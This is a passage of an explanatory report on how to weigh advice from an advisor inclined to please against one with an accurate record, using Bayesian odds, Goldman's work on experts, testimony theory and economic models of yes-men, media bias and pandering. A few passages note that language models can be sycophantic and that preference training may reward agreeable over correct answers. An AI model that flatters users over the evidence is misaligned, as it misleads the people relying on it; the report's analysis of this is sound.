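# How to weigh an advisor who wants to please you against one with a record of accuracy

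## What are you weighing when you take an advisor's word?

Most of what people believe about medicine, money, law or history comes from what others tell them. An advisor is any source that answers someone's question, such as a doctor, a friend, a consulting firm or a chatbot. The client is the person who receives the answer and decides what to do with it. How far the client should believe the answer depends on how often the advisor has been right, what the advisor gains by pleasing the client, and whether the advisor reached its view independently of the client and other advisors.

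Suppose a woman wants to open a bakery and asks two people whether it will cover its costs by the end of its second year. One is an old friend who ran a shop for twenty years and knows she has already picked out the ovens. The other is an analyst at a lending firm who has never met her. He is blunt, even rude, but he has given a yes or no on 50 earlier shops, and his firm checked the results and found he was right about 45. The friend says yes, and the analyst says no.

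Siding with the analyst seems the obvious choice and may be right, but the friend could easily be the better judge of bakeries. She can't tell whether his yes comes from twenty years behind a counter or from not wanting to spoil her evening.

### Not knowing and not saying

An advisor can give a false answer because he does not know the true one, or because he knows it and says something else. Hume drew the same distinction in 1748 in *Of Miracles*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. He imagines a man who claims to have seen the dead restored to life, and asks whether it is more probable that the man "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event happened.

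Poor judgment and flattery can occur separately, so it helps to have a number for each. An advisor's competence, written *a*, is the probability that its unbiased judgment is correct on a yes-or-no question. Its pleasing rate, written *s*, is the probability that it endorses the client's stated view whatever it judges to be true. If the friend has a competence of 0.95 and a pleasing rate of 0.7, he is a better judge than the analyst but still automatically agrees with the client seven times in ten.

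A stake in pleasing is anything that rewards the advisor for the client's approval rather than for being right, such as a renewed contract or a continued friendship. The stake is part of the advisor's situation and doesn't determine the pleasing rate, which describes the advisor's conduct, because some people tell the truth even when they have a great deal to lose.

The faults are harder to tell apart when the advisor has fooled himself. Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that an interest can bias an expert's opinion even when the expert is sincere. His example is a witness whom defense lawyers hire repeatedly. Her reputation with them depends on how strongly she testifies, and she may come to believe everything she says. It makes little difference to the client whether the advisor is hiding his doubts or has talked himself out of them. Competence refers to the judgment he would reach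 with nothing at stake, so both cases belong under the pleasing rate.

Chatbots can fail in the same two ways. The language models behind them can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the evidence warrants. Any stake a model has comes from how developers train it. Preference training adjusts a model toward answers that people prefer, or that another model predicts they would rate highly. If people rate agreeable answers above correct ones, this training rewards agreement, whether or not the model wants anything.

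### How far a report should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the woman starts with a 50% belief that the bakery will cover its costs and asks an unbiased advisor who is right 90% of the time. He says yes with probability 0.9 if the bakery will cover its costs and 0.1 if it won't. The likelihood ratio of his yes is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so her odds should rise from 1:1 to 9:1, which is a 90% belief. A no from him should lower her belief to 10%.

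For any unbiased advisor of this kind, the ratio is *a* / (1 − *a*). A competence of 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.5, and a competence of 0.99 gives 99. A competence of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. An advisor who always says yes also gives a ratio of 1, however much he knows, because his yes is equally probable in both cases. For pleasing rates between zero and one, the ratio depends on both *a* and *s*.

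The 90% is the right final belief only because she started at even odds. If she had started at odds of 1 to 9, a 10% belief, the same yes would have brought her only to even odds. Even a very good witness may not be enough to make a very improbable story believable. Hume's rule about miracles makes much the same point, that testimony establishes a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened.

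Accuracy of 90% doesn't guarantee a likelihood ratio of 9 either. Suppose 45 of the analyst's 50 shops failed and he said no to all 50. He would still have been right 90% of the time, but his no would be worthless because he gave it to every shop. A ratio of 9 requires him to be right about nine in ten of the shops that survive and nine in ten of the shops that fail.

### What a layperson can check

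In practice, the client has to estimate *a* and *s* from outside. She doesn't know enough about the subject to check the advisor's answer herself, which is why she is asking. Goldman studied a hard version of this problem, in which a novice faces two experts who contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

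A layperson can learn less from experts' arguments than one would hope. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot judge whether it is true and exoteric if she can, and experts' arguments contain many esoteric premises. The novice also has trouble judging how strongly the premises support the conclusion. She can verify the exoteric parts, such as the rent on the bakery and the number of competitors on the street. She can also watch how the advisors respond to each other. If the analyst answers each of the friend's points and the friend never answers the analyst's, that is some evidence that the analyst knows the subject better, even if she cannot tell whether the answers are sound. Goldman warns that quickness and polish are much less reliable signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

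Agreement from other experts doesn't always add evidence, though it is tempting to rely on because it is easy to count. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. If the guru is reliable, every disciple is just as reliable, yet a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the disciples. Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. Suppose one expert believes a claim and a second expert then agrees. The second opinion adds weight only if the second expert is more likely to go along with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Even a follower who goes along only 80% of the time, or 40%, adds nothing if the percentage is the same in both cases. The novice can look into how the second expert came to agree. A separate observation or experiment would count, and so would a serious search for flaws in the first expert's reasoning.

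You are weighing the advisor's independence. An advisor is independent when its errors are unrelated to another advisor's errors and its answer is unrelated to what the client already thinks. Goldman's proof about the disciples also applies to the flatterer, who is in effect a disciple of the client. If the friend would have agreed just as readily had the woman been wrong, his agreement gives her no new reason to think she is right.

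Third-party appraisals include ratings by other experts, degrees, licenses and work experience. A layperson can usually find out whether a credential exists and who issued it, but it is harder to judge whether the issuer deserves trust. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement because authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore about as trustworthy as the field behind it. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had many credentials but doubtful expertise.

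An advisor's interests are among the easier things for a novice to discover, since she can often find out who pays him and what he would lose by saying no. Goldman reports a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Slanted analysis may not explain the whole gap, because companies may also choose to fund studies of drugs they already expect to look good. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to spot. Researchers who compete for funding may habitually overstate their evidence to the public, and then the colleagues who agree with an expert and the bodies that certify him are under the same pressure as he is.

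Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence, but a novice seems unable to check an expert's past answers against what turned out to be true. He answers that a statement can be esoteric when it is made, meaning that novices can't judge it, and become exoteric later, when they can. In 2000 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Similarly, a driver who could not have named the fault in her car can see that it runs after the mechanic's repair. Luck is a poor explanation of repeated success when the expert had to pick one answer from thousands, as a doctor does in choosing a medicine. Once a novice has verified a few experts this way, she has grounds for some trust in the people they trained or vouch for.

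All this depends on ground-truth feedback, meaning that the client must learn the correct answer from a source other than the advisor. With enough of it, she can also check the advisor's calibration, or how closely his stated confidence matches the share of his answers that prove correct. A client can be well or badly calibrated too, depending on whether her trust matches the advisor's real accuracy. Often this feedback is unavailable. As Goldman says, a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how the two expert witnesses did in the past. Also, the analyst built his record by advising strangers, so it does not show what he would tell someone whose approval he needed.

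### Trust before the evidence is in

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what a client should do when she has almost none of this evidence. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most on both sides agree that people gain knowledge from what others tell them, but disagree about how and when.

Reductionists, who trace their view to Hume, hold that trust in a speaker has to rest on other evidence. Hume thought that people believe witnesses only because they have found reports to match the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out a modern version, in which a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable and must have no unanswered reason for doubt. The positive reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. Reductionists fear that without some such demand, gullibility would be acceptable and a reader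 could justifiably believe a random blogger. Critics reply that the demand is too strict. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to check her parents' reliability, yet she surely learns things from them. A traveler who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems right to believe the answer, though he knows almost nothing about the stranger.

Anti-reductionists follow Thomas Reid, who compared trust in speech to trust in the senses. He thought God or nature has disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to have some sense of when a speaker doesn't deserve belief. Tyler Burge, quoted by Goldman, wrote in 1993 that a person who understands what others present as true may accept it "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so." Critics object that this makes trust too easy. In one of their cases, aliens drop a notebook, in what appears to be English, reporting that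 tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it still seems rash.

An advisor's known stake in pleasing you is a reason for care on either view. Hume lists among the grounds for suspicion that witnesses "have an interest in what they affirm," and one of his examples comes close to flattery. In country towns, two young people of equal rank can hardly meet twice before the neighbors have them married. People spread such news because they enjoy telling it, and a sensible person waits for better evidence. *Social Epistemology*, an open textbook from Rebus Community, gives a reductionist argument for treating assertions as evidence. People tend to assert only what they have evidence for, so an assertion is evidence that the speaker has evidence, and evidence of evidence is evidence. The first step of this argument fails if the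 speaker would have said the same thing without evidence.

For the anti-reductionist, a known stake can be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a defeater, something that indicates that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true. In Goldman's example, a man resting in his parked car with his eyes shut believes somebody's description of the passing traffic until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A stake in pleasing is usually a weaker defeater than a blindfold. The friend can see, but he may be describing the car she hopes to see, so his yes deserves less weight, although his stake doesn't show that it is wrong.

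Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about whether a client may trust an advisor when he may have stakes she does not know about. A reductionist wants some ground for thinking the advisor reliable before she believes him, while an anti-reductionist lets her believe him until she finds a reason for doubt. But as Goldman observes, a presumption of trust does not help when advisors conflict. Even if the woman with the bakery is entitled to presume that each of her two advisors is telling the truth, she cannot believe them both, so she has to go by what she can find out about them.

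## How much is agreement worth from an advisor who wants to please you?

If the woman with the bakery can roughly estimate her friend's competence, *a*, and his pleasing rate, *s*, she can work out how much his yes is worth and how much a no would have been worth.

Suppose the client has told the advisor what she thinks. If her view is true, he says yes either because he is pleasing her (probability *s*) or because he is being candid and has judged correctly (probability (1 − *s*)*a*). If her view is false, he says yes either because he is pleasing her or because he is candid and mistaken (probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)). Dividing the total for a true view by the total for a false one gives the likelihood ratio of his yes:

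[*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*] / [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)]

He says no only if he is being candid and thinks she is wrong. That happens with probability (1 − *s*)*a* if her view is false and (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*) if it is true. The (1 − *s*) cancels, so his no multiplies the odds that her view is false by *a* / (1 − *a*), the same as a no from an equally accurate unbiased advisor.

An advisor with a competence of 0.9 and a pleasing rate of 0.5 says yes with probability 0.95 if the client's view is true and 0.55 if it is false, a ratio of 1.73. If she starts at even odds, his yes should raise her belief to 63%. If she ignored his wish to please, she would raise it to 90%. He says no with probability 0.45 if the view is false and 0.05 if it is true, a ratio of 9, so his no should lower her belief from 50% to 10%.

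A client who correctly allows for her advisor's wish to please isn't misled on average. If she starts at 50%, she will hear a yes three times in four and move to 63%, and hear a no one time in four and drop to 10%, which averages out to 50%. But she learns less from him, because half the time his answer carries no information.

Greater expertise adds surprisingly little to the value of a yes from an advisor who wants to please. If the advisor were never wrong, the ratio for a yes would be 1/*s*, so a yes from someone who automatically agrees half the time can at most double the client's odds. The bakery friend has a competence of 0.95 and a pleasing rate of 0.7, so his yes multiplies the odds by only 1.38, while his no divides them by 19. He said yes and the analyst said no. If the analyst's answers shift the odds by a factor of 9, the two men's errors are unrelated and the woman started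 at even odds, she should now put the bakery's chances at about 13%. If the friend had said no and the analyst yes, she should have put them at about 32%, because the friend's no would outweigh the analyst's yes.

The same arithmetic applies when the client doesn't know which kind of advisor she has. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, models a decision maker whose advisor is either honest or biased. In the last round of his game, the biased advisor gives the same answer, here a yes, regardless of the evidence. If half of all advisors are biased and the honest ones are right 90% of the time, a yes again moves even odds to 63%. But a no in that round proves that the advisor is honest, so if the client could ask him something else, his yes would multiply the odds by the full 9. Someone who flatters at random half the time could say no to one question and still flatter her on the next.

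### Which advisor should the client ask?

At even odds, the pleasing advisor is as useful as a less perceptive one who has no bias and is right 70% of the time, because a client who follows either one makes the right choice 70% of the time.

Suppose instead that the client is 80% sure of her view. If the unbiased advisor says no, her belief falls only to 63%, so she goes ahead anyway. His answer can't change her decision, so she is right 80% of the time, as she would be without him. If the pleasing advisor says no, her belief falls to 31% and she changes her mind. He says no in 13 cases out of 100. In 9 of them she avoids a mistake and in 4 she abandons a good decision, so she ends up right 85% of the time.

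If she follows the pleasing advisor's answer, her chance of being right is *s* × (her own belief) + (1 − *s*) × *a*. Half the time the advisor repeats her own opinion, and otherwise she gets a judgment that is right 90% of the time. The table shows how often she chooses correctly if she makes the best use of each advisor's answer.

| Client's belief in her stated view | No advice | Unbiased advisor, right 70% of the time | Pleasing advisor, *a* = 0.9, *s* = 0.5 |
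|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The better advisor depends on how sure the client already is. A client who half doubts her idea should ask the unbiased advisor, while one who is fairly confident should ask the pleaser and listen for a no. Once she is more than 90% sure, neither advisor can change her decision. An equally competent advisor who never flattered would still be better than the pleaser, making her right 90% of the time in every row. Flattery therefore lowers her accuracy by 20 percentage points at even odds and by 5 points at 80%.

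In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) made the general case for biased advice by asking how a rational decision maker should use advisors who are sometimes wrong. He showed that consulting sources that share your leanings is rational under certain reasonable circumstances, even though it looks closed-minded, and even when biased advice is no easier to get than any other kind. Myers (1998) applied his argument to three foreign policy decisions in *When biased advice is a good thing*. She argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor can alert a leader to a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral advisor cannot.

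A model in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) helps show the reason. A policymaker is considering a project whose outcome only her advisor knows. Suppose, with numbers added here for illustration, that she expects to gain 4 from it, plus or minus a random amount spread evenly between −10 and +10. Without advice she goes ahead and gains 4 on average. A neutral advisor, who recommends against the project whenever the random part is negative, raises her average to 4.5. An advisor who shares her enthusiasm raises it to 4.9, because he warns her only when the random part is below −4, when she would lose by going ahead. An advisor who dislikes the project enough to warn her unless the random part exceeds 5 doesn't help, because she still expects to gain 1.5 after his warning and goes ahead anyway.

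Unlike a flatterer, the enthusiast in this model answers honestly by his own standards, which happen to match hers. But he too speaks against the project less often, so when he does, she has reason to stop.

People don't seem to grasp this very well when they choose advisors. In *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024), 201 Americans guessed the color of a ball drawn from an urn of ten blue and red balls. Before guessing, each participant had to consult one of two experts. The "Blue Expert" came from a group in which some members knew the color and reported it truthfully, while the rest always said blue. The "Red Expert" came from a similar group whose uninformed members always said red. Blue was the more likely color in every version of the experiment.

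When the two groups had equal shares of informed experts, the Blue Expert was the better choice, and participants picked him in 66% of decisions when six balls were blue and 70% when eight were. In other versions, 70% of the Red Experts knew the color, compared with 30% of the Blue ones. That made the Red Expert the better choice with six blue balls but useless with eight, because even if he said red, the ball was still more likely to be blue. With eight, participants would be right 80% of the time if they relied on him and 86% if they relied on the Blue Expert. Yet they consulted the Red Expert in about 76% of decisions in both cases. Montanari and Nunnari suspect that participants followed a rule of thumb, "listen to the most reliable source," and gave too little weight to what they knew beforehand. The rule usually works well, but it fails with eight blue balls because an advisor is useful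 only if he might change the decision.

Calvert's advice can be taken too far. Wing Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, agrees that an advisor who is quick to recommend the alternative is of little use to someone with a strong predisposition. But people who therefore prefer like-minded advisors will mostly hear their existing beliefs confirmed, and if information takes money or effort to get, their bias can last forever. A client may choose each advisor sensibly and still learn very slowly that she is wrong.

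Competence may also depend on whether the advisor agrees with the client. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2007) studied advisors who want the same things as the decision maker but start out with different beliefs. An advisor who disagrees has more reason to look for evidence, though he also reveals less of what he finds. They conclude that a decision maker does best to choose an advisor who disagrees at least somewhat. The 0.9 in the table is based on the assumption that the advisor is informed, but a friend who already likes the bakery plan may never check the rent.

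### Advice against the advisor's own leaning

The formula also applies to an advisor who has a known leaning but no wish to please the client. For him, *s* is the probability that he gives his favored answer whatever the evidence. Richard Nixon's opening to China is the standard political example of someone going against a known leaning. Nixon had spent the fifties and sixties building a record as an anti-communist, so when he proposed better relations with Beijing, few people could attribute it to sympathy for communism.

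Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, start from the fact that politicians in office know more than voters about how a policy will work out. When a right-wing government proposes a right-wing policy, voters can't tell whether circumstances call for it or whether the government would have proposed it anyway. They have less reason to be suspicious when a left-wing government proposes it. In an early draft, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) conclude that right-wing parties are more likely to carry out moderate right-wing policies, while left-wing parties are more likely to carry out extreme ones. The reverse holds for left-wing policies. Besides Nixon, Cukierman and Tommasi mention Menachem Begin, the hawkish Israeli prime minister who gave up the Sinai peninsula for peace with Egypt, and Carlos Menem, the Peronist president who brought market reforms to Argentina.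 They acknowledge that Margaret Thatcher is a clear counterexample, since she privatized industries just as her party would have wished.

The effect depends on what the disagreement is about. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) distinguishes issues on which everyone could agree if they had the same information from issues of values, where more information would not produce agreement. A politician who supports the other side's policy gives voters evidence about the facts. Similarly, the friend's no is evidence about the bakery if he and the woman both want it to make money. If he thinks she should care less about money and spend more time with her family, his no may have little to do with whether the bakery will cover its costs.

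The law of evidence relies on similar reasoning. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception for a statement so contrary to the speaker's financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it "only if the person believed it to be true." In *Williamson v. United States*, the Supreme Court explained that "even reasonable people who are not especially honest" tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. The speaker's general honesty matters less here, just as *s* doesn't affect the value of a no.

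His competence still matters. A teaching text from Lewis & Clark Law School lists the hazards of hearsay: the speaker may be lying, may have misperceived the events, may remember them badly, or may be misunderstood. When someone speaks against their own interest, there is less reason to worry that they are lying, but they may still have misperceived or misremembered the events. A no from a friend who knew nothing about shops would be worthless, even if he was reluctant to say it.

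The court in *Williamson* also limited the exception to the parts of a confession that hurt the speaker, excluding the parts that shift blame to someone else. A client can divide advice the same way. If the friend tells her that the rent is too high but her bread will draw people from three towns away, the remark about the rent deserves more weight.

Stock recommendations offer a rough test. Analysts at investment banks have had reason to speak well of companies whose business their banks want, while independent research firms have no such business to protect. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) compared the two in *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*. According to UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says*, the independents' "buy" recommendations outperformed the banks' by about 8 percentage points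 a year between 1996 and mid-2003, but the banks' "hold" and "sell" recommendations did better by 4 points.

The formula predicts the weaker "buy," but it predicts a tie on "sell" if both groups were equally competent. Perhaps the bank analysts knew more, or covered different companies. They may also have been selective about when to disappoint a company. The formula treats pleasing as random, regardless of the strength of the evidence, but a reluctant advisor may keep mild doubts to himself and speak up only about serious ones. Suppose half of an advisor's judgments are firm and right 98% of the time, and the other half are hunches and right 82% of the time, for an overall competence of 0.9. If he contradicts the client only when his judgment is firm, his no is worth 49 rather than 9.

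### When the pleasing rate is not fixed

The confident client gained most from the pleasing advisor because he still contradicted her now and then. He may stop doing so if he can see how much she cares about her view. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) shows in a formal model that people give a sufficiently biased policymaker information that shares the policymaker's bias. Suppose the advisor's pleasing rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the client grows more attached to her view. His no still multiplies the odds that she is wrong by 9, but a client who is 80% sure will now hear it less than 3% of the time instead of 13%. Her chance of choosing correctly drops from 85% to 81%, barely above the 80% she would have without asking him, even though his manner may not have changed.

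An advisor may also contradict a client to look independent. Morris modeled this for an advisor who expects to be asked again. The advisor gives an answer, the truth comes out, and the decision maker revises her opinion of him before asking the next question.

Suppose again that half of advisors are honest and right 90% of the time, and that the other half always give the favored answer. If an honest advisor gives the favored answer and turns out to be right, her reputation falls from a 50% chance of being honest to 47%, because a biased advisor would always have given that answer too. If she turns out to be wrong, it falls to 9%. If she gives the other answer, it rises to 100%, whether she was right or wrong.

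In the cases Morris works through in detail, the biased advisor sometimes gives the unfavored answer to build up her reputation, but only when her evidence points that way. The honest advisor is the one tempted to fake disagreement, because she may find that the favored answer is correct and not want to sound like a partisan. Morris's opening example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She may recommend affirmative action anyway, so that policymakers will keep listening to her on other subjects. If an honest advisor who is right 90% of the time changes one in ten of her yeses to a no, the value of her no falls from 9 to 4.8.

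The more often honest advisors avoid the favored answer, the more suspicious it looks, and the less a biased advisor gains by giving it. Morris proves that if the honest advisor cares enough about being heard later, nobody's answer in the first round carries any information. The decision maker's vigilance can also push biased advisors to answer more truthfully and help her learn which kind of advisor she has. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from lost candor. *Good Lies* (2019), a later paper on the same problem, finds that lying may even leave the decision maker better off when biased experts do most of it and she cares enough about her future choices.

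Morris's biased advisor wants a particular decision, so she works against her own interest whenever she argues against it. A flatterer who only wants to be liked can disagree about things that don't matter. If he says no at random one time in ten when he would otherwise have flattered the client, the value of his no falls from 9 to 5. The woman shouldn't conclude that her friend is candid just because he dislikes the lettering on her sign. Morris's proof that information disappears applies only when the present question matters little compared with later ones, which is another reason to be wary of disagreements that have little consequence for the advisor. Nixon's had real consequences for him, since in Cukierman and Tommasi's account a proposal commits the politician to carrying out the policy. In Morris's model, concern for reputation can keep advisors truthful if they can prove afterward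 what evidence they had.

An advisor can also please without saying anything false. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) distinguish bias by commission, where a report may be false, from bias by omission, where a source may fail to report something that would have revealed the truth. The friend could truthfully tell the woman that her bread is good, the street is busy, and the nearest competitor is closing, but not mention the rent. Almost any plan has three good points, and he would have found them whether or not hers was sound. The lack of a warning is more useful evidence. Suppose he knows of a fatal problem in 90% of doomed plans, never in sound ones, and mentions it half the time. She is then 1.82 times as likely to hear no warning if the plan is sound as if it is doomed, which makes his silence about as weak a sign as the flatterer's yes.

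If a confident client knows that her advisors may leave things out but never lie, she may do better with one who is eager to find fault. Such an advisor will rarely miss a real problem and, by assumption, won't invent one. This reverses the earlier case for a like-minded advisor, which was that a faultfinder objects too often to be taken seriously. The effect of selected truths over a long conversation is harder to work out and is discussed later.

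The client usually doesn't know *s*, but for a single answer she can use the average of her guesses. If she thinks her advisor's pleasing rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, his first yes is worth 1.73, the same as if she knew the rate was 0.5. His no is worth 9 whatever she thinks about *s*, provided she is right about *a*.

Repeated agreement is harder to interpret, because every yes is also evidence about the advisor. Suppose two clients each hear yes from him on ten separate questions and never learn the answers. One thought each time that her view was as likely to be wrong as right. She should now be over 99% sure that he is the flatterer with the 0.9 pleasing rate, since a candid advisor would have contradicted her several times. The other was 95% sure of her view each time. She expected almost anyone to say yes, so she should be only 77% sure that he is a flatterer. In *Biased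 Information and Opinion Polarisation*, Richard Suen (2025) shows that when people don't know how biased a source is and disagree about it, those who start with different beliefs can draw drastically different conclusions from the same reports, even if they all reason correctly. A more confident client is therefore slower to notice that she is being flattered, and more agreement will teach her very little unless she finds a way to test her advisor.

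## When do advisors tell clients what they want to hear?

So far this report has treated the pleasing rate as a fixed trait of the advisor. The bakery friend flatters the woman because he likes her and doesn't want to spoil her evening. But an advisor with no feelings about his client may also shade his answer toward hers, and economists have described several ways she gives him reason to. One is that she often rewards him before she knows whether he was right.

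### A boss who can check only against her own opinion

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studies firms that have to judge their workers subjectively. In a simple numerical example, the owner of a bakery chain asks an employee how many loaves a day a new branch should bake to earn the most. Nobody will ever learn the right number for certain. Her own estimate has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 20 loaves. An employee who spends a week studying the street has a typical error of 10, and one who guesses from his desk has a typical error of 40. She can't see how hard he worked, but careful estimates are usually closer to hers, with a typical gap of 22 loaves against 45 for a guess, so she pays a bonus that grows as the gap shrinks.

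The bonus works as long as the employee knows nothing about her estimate, because his own figure is then also his best guess at hers. Suppose, though, that he calculates 100 loaves from his work and then picks up a hint, typically accurate to within 10 loaves, that she has 160 in mind. If he treats her opinion as one more piece of rather weak evidence, his best estimate of the right number is 110. But the bonus depends on her number, and his best guess at that is 150, so he reports 150.

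The owner loses much of the report's value even if she knows the employee is shading it and corrects for that perfectly. Combined with her own estimate, an honest report would have cut her typical error from 20 loaves to about 9. The shaded report cuts it only to 18.6, slightly worse than the 17.9 she would get with an honest employee who never left his desk. Losses like this are why Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to drop incentive pay altogether. A worker on a flat wage has less reason to work hard, but also less reason to echo his boss. Prendergast also expects the desire to conform to make firms more centralized.

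A firm could avoid the problem by paying for results it can measure, but few complex jobs allow that. Prendergast (1999) explains that a contract can rarely specify everything a job involves, and that workers paid for only some of their tasks neglect the others. Firms therefore rely on a supervisor's judgment. People who rate a chatbot's answers on subjects they don't know are in much the same position as that supervisor, and preference training turns their ratings into the model's reward.

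If the employee knew the owner's figure exactly, he would repeat it and she would learn nothing, so she should hide it until he has reported. In *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that real bosses surrounded by yes-men make their opinions clear. He suggests that they want to display dominance, or that they have bosses of their own who would think less of a manager whose staff disagreed with her. He offers no data for either explanation. If the second is right, some clients want agreement to impress somebody else, and a better way to check the answer wouldn't change much.

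### An advisor who only wants a name for accuracy

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, show that an advisor may slant his answers toward what a client already believes, even if all he wants is a reputation for being right. They write about news outlets, whose audiences often can't check a story for themselves. Someone who is fairly sure of her own view will reasonably suspect that an outlet that contradicts it is a poor one.

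Suppose a client is 80% sure of her view. Half the advisors she might meet are experts, who are right 90% of the time, and the other half are mediocre and right 60% of the time. If they all answer candidly, an expert will agree with her 74% of the time and a mediocre advisor 56% of the time. If she reasons correctly, agreement will raise her estimate of the chance that her advisor is an expert from 50% to 57%, and disagreement will lower it to 37%.

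Suppose an expert also started out 80% sure that the client's view was right, but evidence has lowered his confidence to 31%. If she will learn the truth, he should say no, because he will probably be proved right. That would raise his standing to 60%, while a mistake would cut it to 20%. If she will never learn the truth, he does better to say yes. As long as she takes his answers at face value, he does better to say no only if the chance that she will learn the truth is above 56%.

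Once a client suspects her advisor of telling her what she wants to hear, his agreement will impress her less. That weakens his temptation to please her but may not remove it. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of the news market, bias can arise even when it leaves everyone worse off, including the news outlets.

The more confident a client is, the more an advisor whose competence she doubts gains by repeating what she already believes. If she thought both answers equally likely, his agreement would tell her nothing about his competence, and he would have no reason to fake it. If she were 95% sure of one answer, his disagreement would lower her estimate of the chance that he is an expert from 50% to 25%. Morris's honest advisor, by contrast, was tempted to disagree because his client doubted his honesty, and contradicting the line expected of a partisan would keep him from sounding like one.

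According to the model, bias should be less severe when the audience gets independent evidence about what happened, and competition between independently owned outlets can reduce it. A rival's report can provide such evidence, so an outlet that slants a story has more to lose when another may print the facts. Gentzkow and Shapiro report varied evidence that fits both predictions.

### Why kind answers are vague

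An advisor with a numerical estimate can also be kind by leaving the number out. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed a better-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. They found that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the messages carry more information when the sender's and receiver's preferences are more alike.

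Suppose the friend knows the bakery's chance of success, while the woman thinks every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. He wants her estimate to be 10 percentage points above the true chance, and he is unhappier the further it is from that point in either direction. She wants her estimate to be accurate, and she knows he wants it to be 10 points too high.

If the client took the advisor's figures literally, he would add 10 percentage points to each. She would learn to subtract 10, he would then add more, and exact figures would lose their meaning. He can still inform her by giving one of two rough answers. He says "drop it" when the chance is below 30%, so her average estimate is 15%, and "go for it" when it is higher, so her average estimate is 65%. If the real chance is 20%, he wants her to believe 30%, and he tells her to drop it because 15% is closer to 30% than 65% is. The dividing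 line is 30% because at that chance he wants her to believe 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%.

Neither answer is a lie, but he would say "go for it" whether her chance of success was 35% or 95%. His advice reduces her typical error from 29 percentage points to 18, while an exact figure she could believe would have reduced it to zero. The discouraging answer covers a narrower range of chances, so again she learns more from a no.

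He could tell her more if their wishes were closer. If he wanted her to be only 5 points too hopeful, he could use three grades of answer, and at 2 points he could use five. At 25 points or more, nothing he says can change her mind, even though he knows the exact chance and she would pay to hear it. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such answers exist, but they confirmed the theorem and supplied a new proof.

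These results assume that the woman knows how biased her friend is and corrects for it. A client who took "go for it" as a precise forecast would be worse off than the model implies, and the model doesn't show whether real clients make this correction.

### Recommending what the client will accept

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes an advisor and a client who rank the available projects the same way, yet the advisor sometimes recommends the worse one. They disagree only about turning every project down, which benefits the client but not the advisor.

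Their worked example fits the bakery. A consultant knows the value of two sites and earns a share of whatever the bakery makes, so he wants the woman to pick the better one. Site 1, in a new development, is worth either 1 or 7. Site 2, on the old high street, is worth either 4 or 6. Each site's two values are equally likely. She can also stay in her present job, which is worth 5.2 to her and nothing to him.

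If the advisor always named the better site, he would recommend site 1 only when it was worth 7, and the client would accept. He would recommend site 2 whenever site 1 was worth 1. Site 2 would then be worth 5 on average, so she would stay in her job. Now suppose he knows that site 1 is worth 1 and site 2 is worth 4. He would gain nothing by truthfully recommending site 2, because she would turn it down, but he would gain by falsely recommending site 1, because she would accept.

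In the outcome Che and colleagues derive, he gives the false recommendation a third of the time in that situation. This raises the average value of site 2, when he recommends it, to exactly 5.2. She always accepts site 1 and accepts site 2 one time in four. He is pandering, which here means recommending the option she will more readily accept. Site 1 is worth less on average, 4 against 5, but a recommendation for it is more persuasive because in most cases he would make it only if the site were worth 7.

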